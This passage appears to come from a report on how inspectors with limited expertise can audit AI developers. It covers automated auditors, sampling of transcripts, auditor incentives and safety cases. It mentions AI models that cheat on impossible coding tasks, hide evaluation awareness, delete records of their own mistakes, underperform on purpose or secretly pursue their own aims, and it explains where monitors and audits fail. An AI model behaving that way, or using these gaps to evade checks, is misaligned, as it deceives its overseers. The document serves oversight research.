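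Three of four human teams solved the puzzle, while a single AI agent solved it 13% of the time. Running many agents helped, but less than one might expect. Four independent attempts would include at least one success about 43% of the time (1 − 0.87⁴), so the agents probably repeated each other's mistakes or lost some right answers when they combined their findings.

Automated auditors are better at producing evidence than at interpreting it. In one *AuditBench* case, the planted fault was that the model cheated on impossible programming problems. A tool that reads the model's internals found signs of programming contests, but the auditing agent kept asking general questions about puzzles and missed the fault. In the detection model, such tools raise coverage more than recognition. These agents used Claude Haiku 4.5, and newer models are more capable, so the results are not an upper limit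 on what automated auditors can do.

Some tools can show auditors things that even an expert could not find in a transcript. A natural language autoencoder uses one copy of a model to describe the target's internal activity in words, and a second copy to reconstruct that activity from the description. Training rewards descriptions that allow an accurate reconstruction. In a test of whether Claude would take destructive actions while coding, these descriptions showed signs of evaluation awareness 16% of the time, although Claude never mentioned it. In real use by people who had shared their data, the figure was below 1%. Unspoken evaluation awareness is one of the main obstacles to auditing AI, so these descriptions are useful, but they can be wrong, and Anthropic looks for independent evidence before relying on them.

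### Whether the tools close the gap

Critics can object that the companies under audit make many of the best tools. Anthropic developed Petri and the autoencoders and helped build *AuditBench*. A company might unintentionally build tools that test for the faults it already worries about. It also knows in advance what a public tool will test. Anthropic has used Petri in assessing every Claude model since Sonnet 4.5.

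Anthropic has partly answered this by handing Petri's development to Meridian Labs, a non-profit, so that outsiders would see its results as neutral. AISI uses Petri in its sabotage tests and has built and published its own evaluation tool, Inspect. Anyone can read the code of such tools and add tests that developers have not seen. But a tool that runs on a commercial model still depends on that model's maker. *Audit tools of the trade* (Slater, Lundqvist and colleagues, 2026) used OpenAI's GPT-5.6 as an auditor, but had to exclude some audits from its analysis because filters blocked them as a possible cybersecurity risk.

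A second difficulty is that an auditor who cannot check a tool simply relies on the tool instead of the developer. Slater and colleagues used Petri to measure how often coding models cheated on impossible tasks, on a scale from 1 to 10. Giving the auditor model real software to draw on cut one average score from 4.8 to 1.3. Giving it records of the tested model's past behaviour raised another from 1.7 to 6.1, and a short summary of the related test, without the records, had much the same effect. The judge models agreed only moderately. An inspector who didn't understand these choices could report almost opposite conclusions about the same model.

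An inspector can check some of a tool's results without understanding how the tool works. If it reports that a model writes malicious code, she can read the transcript and try to repeat the behaviour. If the tool finds no faults, she has no behaviour to repeat, so she needs to know how often it misses them. She can estimate this by testing the tool on models with planted faults.

That estimate may be too optimistic for unfamiliar faults. Goyal and colleagues trained detectors to tell a model's lies from its honest answers. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, the best detectors scored about 0.99 on the kind of lie used in training but averaged 0.67 on new kinds. *Who Does What in AI Auditing?* (2026) recommends that auditors record their tools' versions and prompts and test the tools periodically, as they would the system under audit. This takes some expertise, but one specialist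 could do it for many audits.

Developers also have stronger models than they release, so their staff may have better automated auditors, and the model under audit may be more capable than the inspector's auditing model. An inspector with a weaker model can still succeed if she has more information than the target model accounts for, such as its internal activity or records of its training. She can also run thousands of tests and needs only one to reveal the fault. These advantages will shrink if stronger models become better at hiding their aims across every test.

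The developer could lend the inspector its strongest model, but the model might judge its own work leniently. *Right Answer, Wrong Method* (2026) asked models to look for improper shortcuts in solutions to science problems. GPT-5.2 flagged 35.3% of its own solutions and 41.9% of those by other models. The difference may reflect fewer shortcuts in its work rather than bias, because two rival models flagged only 21.6% of GPT-5.2's solutions. The researchers still barred models from judging their own work. An inspector could follow the same rule by borrowing a rival developer's model, if the rival agreed and the first developer trusted the rival with its secrets.

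Automated auditors narrow the expertise gap when the fault is a familiar type and someone competent sets them up. They help inspectors without specialists much less, even though those inspectors are the most likely to want a substitute for expertise.

### Spending a fixed budget

Suppose an audit team has $150,000 left. It could hire another specialist for a few months, keep its existing auditors at the developer for longer, or buy automated tools and the computing power to run them. The team starts with the earlier figures for access (0.8), coverage (0.5), recognition (0.2) and action (0.9). The effects of each option are invented, but they reflect its strengths and weaknesses.

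| Choice | Access | Coverage | Recognition | Detection rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spend nothing | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.2 | 7.2% |
| Another specialist | 0.8 | 0.55 | 0.4 | 15.8% |
| Longer stay on site | 0.9 | 0.65 | 0.25 | 13.2% |
| Automated tools | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.2 | 11.5% |

The specialist is the best choice here because the team rarely understands what it sees. The tools would bring in many more transcripts, but the same people would still misread most of them. If sorting the extra material left them less time for each finding, and recognition fell from 0.2 to 0.125, the tools would bring no benefit.

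A team that already recognised 60% of faults would start with a detection rate of 21.6% and should choose differently. If another specialist's skills largely duplicated the team's and raised recognition only to 70%, the detection rate would be 27.7%. A longer stay that raised recognition to 65% would give 34.2%, and tools that left it at 60% would give 34.6%. Because the figures are invented, the difference between the last two is too small to favour either, but both are clearly better than adding the specialist.

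With twice the money, the first team could hire the specialist and buy the tools. With coverage of 0.8 and recognition of 0.4, its detection rate would reach 23%. The combined gain would be slightly larger than the sum of the two separate gains, because the specialist could interpret what the tools found. None of the options changes action, so a team whose managers suppress its findings should expect little from any of them.

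The best choice also depends on what the team wants to know. Goyal and colleagues varied access, the number of queries and the size of the detector in simulated audits. More queries and a larger detector helped most in measuring whether a model treated two groups differently. Access to the model's internals mattered most in detecting whether a developer had replaced the model's real answer with another. A team measuring unequal treatment could therefore spend its money on testing from outside, while a team looking for replaced answers would do better to negotiate for access before hiring anyone.

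## Checks that work with less expertise

### Paying auditors to report accurately

Because specialists are scarce, some remedies make the audit depend less on the inspector's skill. Economists have tested one of these remedies, changing who chooses and pays the auditor, in a large experiment.

For *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013), Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues worked with the pollution regulator in the Indian state of Gujarat. Since 1996, plants there with a high potential to pollute had needed a yearly audit, in which a private auditor visited three times to measure pollutants in the air and waste water. Audit teams needed relevant science or engineering degrees, no firm could audit a plant for more than three years in a row, and the regulator could strike off an auditor who filed false reports. But the plant chose and paid its auditor,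 and hardly anyone checked the work. Plants paid about 24,000 rupees on average, although a proper audit of a textile plant, the most common kind, cost about 40,000, so many auditors were probably not taking all the readings.

The two-year experiment covered 473 plants. The researchers randomly chose about half of them for a new system, assigned each of these an auditor at random, and paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees from a central pool. Staff from independent engineering colleges then visited unannounced to repeat a random 20% of the readings, so an auditor who falsified ten readings would have an 89% chance (1 − 0.8¹⁰) of having at least one of them rechecked. In the second year, the more accurate half of the auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter earned 35,000.

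Under the old system, auditors reported that 93% of plants met the limit for particles in the air, and 73% of their readings fell just below it. In the college staff's measurements of the same pollutant, 59% of readings were over the limit. Across all pollutants, about 29% of the auditors' readings falsely showed compliance. The new system cut false reports by about 80% but did not end them. Under it, 39% of auditors' particle readings still fell just below the limit, compared with 14% of the repeat readings.

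Some audit firms worked under both systems at the same time and reported more pollution at plants under the new one. Their skills were presumably much the same under both, so the improvement came from incentives.

Six months after the last audits, plants in the new system were also polluting less than the others, by 0.21 standard deviations. Most of the reduction was in water pollution, and the change in air pollution was too small to distinguish from chance. A few very dirty plants in the comparison group account for part of the result, and capping the top 1% of readings reduces the difference to 0.11 standard deviations. The share of readings within the limits hardly changed, because the dirtiest plants made most of the cuts. These plants faced the greatest risk of punishment if auditors reported honestly. The regulator threatened closure or cut off utilities in more than 70% of cases where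 pollution exceeded ten times the limit, but in under 10% of cases where it was less than one and a half times the limit.

Duflo and colleagues tested the changes as a package, so the experiment can't show how much each contributed. Reported pollution jumped when accuracy pay began, which suggests the pay had its own effect. They think the parts depend on one another. Auditors could take higher pay and still report inaccurately if nobody checked their work, and checks alone would not stop plants from choosing lenient auditors. The researchers also warn that the effect might fade over time, for example if the checkers began to collude with the auditors.

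### When honest auditors cannot see the fault

Gujarat's auditors had poor incentives, but their measurements were easy to make. They and the people who checked their work used the same equipment and procedures, and the law set a numerical limit. Nobody has an equivalent instrument for measuring whether an AI model would deceive its developer.

In the detection model, better incentives mainly raise coverage and action. If they raised coverage from 0.5 to 0.7 and action from 0.9 to 1 in the original hypothetical audit, with access still at 0.8 and recognition at 0.2, the detection rate would rise from 7.2% to 11.2%. Even with perfect access and coverage, the rate could not exceed 20%, because an honest auditor would still fail to recognise four in five faults.

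Accuracy pay could even do harm. In Gujarat, an auditor scored well if her readings matched the second team's. Under the same formula, an AI auditor who found a subtle fault that the second team missed would be counted as inaccurate, while one who also missed it would earn the bonus. Duflo and colleagues mention a theoretical alternative, in which whoever hires the monitor secretly changes something and sees whether the monitor reports it. For AI, this could mean planting a fault in a model and paying the auditor for finding it, although that would only reward skill at finding the kinds of fault people know how to plant.

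Random assignment is also harder when an auditor needs months to learn how a developer works. Duflo and colleagues suggest assigning auditors for more than a year in such cases. Because there are few qualified AI auditors, a lottery might choose among only two or three, but a public body could still appoint the auditor and set the fee.

Brundage and colleagues recommend standard contract terms to stop developers from shopping for a favourable auditor. They also want companies, insurers and philanthropists to fund published assessments of how good auditors are. Their proposed "auditor of auditors" is modelled on the US accounting oversight board, which dates from a 2002 reform. Three former heads of the US securities regulator had also called for companies to change auditors regularly, but Congress did not require this, and companies continued to pay their auditors.

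Gujarat's experience suggests that an overseer of AI auditors should be able to repeat some of their tests. The state's regulator could already punish dishonest auditors, but it considered their reports so unreliable that it gave most of them only a cursory review. Its own inspectors also measured pollution at many of the plants, but nobody routinely repeated an auditor's readings soon after she took them. An overseer that only read AI auditors' reports would have the same problem.

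### Surprise checks and random samples

Auditors in Gujarat scheduled their visits even under the new system, so a plant could run its pollution controls on the day of the visit. Only the repeat readings were unannounced.

An inspector could check an AI developer by surprise, without visiting, by opening an ordinary customer account and running some of the developer's published tests on its product. If the results differ greatly from the published ones, the developer may have released a different version from the one it tested. This check takes little skill, but it doesn't cover internal models. For those, the inspector would need the right to see recent logs at a day's notice. Like surprise audits of medical-device makers, such checks can reveal that a firm isn't following its own documents, but they do little about a bad design.

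She can also read raw records instead of accepting a summary. Suppose a developer has run a model 200,000 times on programming tasks and reports no serious misbehaviour, with twenty transcripts as examples. In fact, once in 1,000 runs the model deletes the record of its own mistake. The staff who wrote the summary may have honestly taken these cases for glitches. If the auditor picks n transcripts at random, the chance that at least one shows the behaviour is

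1 − 0.999ⁿ

The table gives this chance, and then the chance that she notices the behaviour if she recognises it only 20% of the time.

| Transcripts read | Sample contains the behaviour | She recognises it at least once |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 9.5% | 2.0% |
| 1,000 | 63.2% | 18.1% |
| 3,000 | 95.0% | 45.1% |
| 15,000 | Over 99.9% | 95.0% |

Reading 3,000 transcripts at five minutes each would take 250 hours, or about six weeks of full-time work. Several people could share the reading, and they would need less training than someone who designs tests. But the last column is optimistic because it assumes the auditor has a fresh chance of recognising the behaviour each time it appears. If she doesn't know that a deleted record is a bad sign, she will probably miss every case.

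If an inspector reads 3,000 transcripts and none shows a particular behaviour, she can be 95% confident that it occurs less than about once in 1,000 runs. In a product that people use a million times a day, the behaviour could still occur nearly 1,000 times a day. To be equally confident that it occurs less than once in a million runs, she would need about three million transcripts.

Software can search millions of records, and people can then check a random sample of those it did not flag. This finds common errors in the search but not rare ones. When Anthropic searched 481 million transcripts for security incidents, its first scan set aside about 472 million. If people checked a random sample of 3,000 of those and found no incidents, the scan could still have missed about 470,000 cases.

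The auditor must also sample from a complete list. Anthropic's earlier search overlooked a set of transcripts, and randomly sampling the others could not have revealed what was in it. The auditor can compare the number of transcripts with the developer's computing records, which takes bookkeeping more than knowledge of AI. If the records show 220,000 runs and she has 200,000 transcripts, she should ask about the other 20,000. The developer should also finalize the list before it learns which transcripts she will read.

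Random sampling works better for AI than for aircraft factories, because software can record nearly everything a model does, whereas nobody recorded the removal of the door plug's bolts. Sampling ordinary use also reduces the problem of models behaving better in tests, but developers would have to protect their customers' privacy.

### Predictions and fixed limits

A regulator could require a developer to predict how often its system will fail and then compare the prediction with incident data, much as examiners backtest a bank's trading model. Suppose a developer predicts that its agents will commit an average of two unauthorised intrusions per quarter, and they commit eight in one quarter. If the prediction were right and the incidents independent, eight or more would occur in only about one quarter in 900. The inspector can reject the prediction without knowing why the agents misbehaved.

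This check works only for fairly common failures, and a developer may replace its model before enough data accumulate. The developer usually finds and counts the incidents itself, so it can appear accurate by searching less thoroughly. An outsider should therefore check the count, perhaps by sampling the logs.

For rarer dangers, a regulator can set a limit that applies whatever the developer's analysis concludes, as the output floor does for banks. A financial accident shows why this can help. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (Barrett et al., 2026) recounts how the trading firm Knight Capital deployed faulty code in 2012 that sent more than four million orders to the market in 45 minutes. The firm lost over $460 million. A cap on orders per minute would have reduced the loss even if nobody had understood the code.

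Similar limits for AI agents could cap how much money they spend, keep them off the live internet during tests, or stop them from changing the software that monitors them. An inspector can test such a limit by trying to break it. These limits also restrict safe systems, so developers will object, as banks with safe loans do. A limit also has to restrict the right thing. A limit on a model's size may soon be of little use, because newer small models can often do what only large ones could before. A limit on what an agent may do should stay useful for longer.

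### Disclosing changes and bad results

The 2020 aviation Act made manufacturers disclose safety-critical information, but they still had to recognise which information was critical. An AI rule could avoid relying on that judgement by listing changes that a developer must always report, such as new training, weaker filters, or wider access to tools and the internet. An inspector could then learn of a change like the MCAS redesign even if nobody at the developer thought it mattered.

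She would still have to decide whether the change invalidated her audit. Brundage and colleagues propose that every finding come with the conditions under which it holds and lapse automatically when they no longer do. Major releases and serious incidents would trigger a new review. An expert has to choose the conditions, but a clerk or a program could then check them. The main danger is that a developer could report hundreds of small changes a week and bury the important one, perhaps without meaning to.

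Developers should have to report unfavourable test results. If they had to register each major safety test before running it, an inspector could notice a missing result and ask for it without understanding the test. A regulator would also have to make some tests compulsory, or developers might avoid those likely to produce embarrassing results.

### Hearing from employees

A developer's employees have the system knowledge and know-how that inspectors lack. A tip from one of them can turn an open-ended search into a check of a specific claim. If an engineer tells the insulin-pump inspector to reset the clock and watch the next dose, the inspector needs far less expertise to run that test than to think of it.

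*Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World* (Haddon-Cave, 2017), a speech by a British judge who had investigated the loss of a military aircraft, gives some evidence of what employees can add. Senior executives told the inquiry into the Ladbroke Grove rail crash that employees' contributions to safety documents had been surprisingly valuable. Those employees were openly consulted, though, and an employee who contradicts her company takes a much greater risk.

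A protected channel should let an employee contact the inspector directly, without asking a manager or first raising the problem internally, as Boeing's designees had to. Confidentiality agreements should not apply to what she tells the inspector. The law should protect her if she is honest but wrong, because people who know only part of a story will often be mistaken.

Such a channel works best when many people know about a fault. If twenty employees know and each has a 10% chance of reporting it, the chance that at least one does is 88%, assuming they decide independently. With four employees it is 34%, and perhaps only four Boeing designees knew of the ten-second simulator result. AI developers also restrict their most sensitive information to small groups, so a company may easily guess who spoke to an inspector. Employees may also own shares that would lose value if a report delayed a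 product. No channel can reveal a fault that nobody inside the company has noticed.

### Repeating the work with a second team

A second team can catch the first team's mistakes without having more expertise. Rerunning the same tests may reveal false reporting and simple errors, but it does not address evaluation awareness. Designing new tests may also reveal a flaw in the first team's method.

Both teams need enough runs. If the first team sees a model misbehave in 3 of 1,000 runs and the second team sees none in another 1,000, the second result doesn't prove the first wrong. A behaviour with a true rate of 0.3% would not appear in 1,000 runs about 5% of the time. A developer could present the second result as a refutation, and an inspector would need some knowledge of statistics to answer it.

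The second team should reach its own view before it reads the first team's conclusions. Barrett and colleagues recommend that reviewers assess some questions individually before discussing them, so that neither the developer nor a confident colleague steers their judgment. Working in this order costs little, but a complete second audit would cost about as much as the first. As in Gujarat, rechecking a random 20% of the work might be enough to discourage dishonesty, though it would miss most honest mistakes.

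### Making the developer prove its system safe

All of these checks rely on someone outside the firm to find the problem, or on an employee willing to report it. A safety case instead requires the firm to show, through a structured argument backed by evidence, that its system is acceptably safe. Britain formally introduced safety cases in its nuclear industry in 1965, according to *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026), and Anthropic and Google DeepMind have included them in their safety frameworks.

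In an ordinary audit, an inspector's ignorance helps the firm, because a system passes if she finds no fault. With a safety case, the firm must argue that its system is safe, and she can refuse approval if the argument does not convince her. This gives the firm's experts a reason to explain the system clearly. They also have to state their assumptions. If Boeing had been required to argue that no single failure could make MCAS dangerous, it would have had to reveal that MCAS relied on one sensor, and an engineer with general knowledge could have objected. Unlike the other checks, a safety case also offers some protection when nobody understands why a model behaves well, because the developer cannot complete its argument and the system does not pass.

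But the inspector still has to judge the argument. If only another expert would notice its flaw, a less expert reader may find it entirely convincing. The people who write safety cases may not see the flaw either, because they tend to look for evidence that supports their conclusion. Hobbs (2015), in *Confirmation Bias within Safety Case Arguments*, reports research suggesting that writing a safety case free of this bias is extremely difficult or even impossible. At the Ladbroke Grove inquiry, a former railway inspector testified that auditors followed paper trails, perhaps because they lacked skill, and seldom asked whether the safety case itself was adequate.

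### The loss of Nimrod XV230

On 2 September 2006, a British military aircraft, Nimrod XV230, caught fire over Afghanistan and exploded, killing all 14 people on board. Fuel had probably leaked onto a very hot pipe. Charles Haddon-Cave investigated the accident for the government and published *The Nimrod Review* (2009).

The Nimrod's safety case took nearly four years and cost more than £400,000, according to the London Review of Books' *Normalisation of Deviance*. BAE Systems, the manufacturer, did most of the work. It left 40% of the hazards "Open" and 30% "Unclassified", including the one that probably destroyed the aircraft. Haddon-Cave found that BAE had deliberately not told its customer, the Ministry of Defence, how many hazards remained. QinetiQ, the independent adviser, approved the work without reading any of BAE's reports. Nearly everyone involved assumed the Nimrod was safe anyway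 because it had flown for 30 years.

People often cite this case as a reason not to rely on persuasive documents, but much of the failure had little to do with expertise. Anyone who read the reports carefully could have counted the open hazards and asked about them. Requiring the reports to state that number on the first page might have been enough. However, the ministry's own team later assessed the remaining hazards and rated the fatal one "Tolerable". The team examined the fault and did not recognise the danger, which is what critics of safety cases fear.

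Leveson (2011) criticizes safety cases more broadly in *The Use of Safety Cases in Certification and Regulation*, arguing that some industries that use them, such as offshore oil, have had much higher accident rates. Wilkinson calls this a "bold statement" in *Wilkinson Review of Leveson Paper*. Drilling for oil at sea is dangerous under any rules, so comparing industries does not isolate the effect of safety cases.

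### Can safety cases be made harder to fake?

Haddon-Cave still considers safety cases "invaluable" when people use them properly. The Nimrod Review recommended using shorter documents, called "risk cases", to argue that particular risks are under control instead of assuming that the system is safe. The people who flew and maintained the aircraft would have a major role in writing them. According to Feakins and colleagues, the Ministry of Defence later rejected risk cases.

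Haddon-Cave also wanted the regulator or the armed forces to write these documents instead of the manufacturer. The air force had decades of experience with the Nimrod, but an AI inspector has no comparable experience with a new model. If she had to write the safety case, the burden of proof would return to the person who knows less.

Another option is to pay reviewers to argue against a developer's safety case. Barrett and colleagues did this with the one Google DeepMind published for Gemini 2.5 Pro. DeepMind argued that a model could cause severe harm by secretly pursuing its own aims only if it had both basic awareness of its own situation and the stealth of a highly skilled human, and that Gemini lacked these abilities. Six reviewers spent about four person-months in total and wrote three "counter-cases" against the most important parts of the safety case.

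The reviewers found several gaps that took little knowledge of AI to see. DeepMind had not defined "severe harm", or made clear whether "internal deployment" meant a few research teams or all of Google, with about 185,000 employees. For the premise that people under normal oversight cannot cause severe harm, DeepMind described its evidence as "threat modelling and examples", but the reviewers found only a short paragraph of assertion. As a counterexample, they cited a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike that crashed 8.5 million computers in 2024. Although that was an accident and DeepMind's argument concerned deliberate sabotage, a malicious change might also get past ordinary controls if a careless one can.

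Other gaps took more expertise to find. The reviewers judged that DeepMind's tests moderately supported the claim that the model lacked stealth on the tested tasks, but only weakly supported the claim that it lacked stealth in real use. They also noted that DeepMind had not ruled out that the model had done badly on purpose. The review team included specialists in safety engineering, machine learning and AI evaluation, so the exercise doesn't show that novices could have done the same, and no one knows what the reviewers missed. But an inspector who reads a case and a good counter-case has a somewhat easier task than one who must find the flaw alone, because she can ask each side to answer the other.

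Feakins and colleagues think that AI developers often write safety cases too late. In aviation, engineers build the safety case while they design the aircraft, and test flights supply only part of the evidence. Safety cases for AI mostly rely on tests of a finished model, and may become what critics call "paper safety", documents that justify a decision already made. Starting earlier would let inspectors question how a developer trains its model. But it might help less than in aviation, because much of a model's behaviour comes from training without developers designing each part, and they cannot trace most of it back to particular decisions.

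Time is also an obstacle, because four person-months were enough for only one round of criticism. Barrett and colleagues write that if they had worked more closely with DeepMind, they could have rejected the case early and asked for the missing information before going further. An inspector with modest expertise could do the same, but only if the developer had to wait for her approval.
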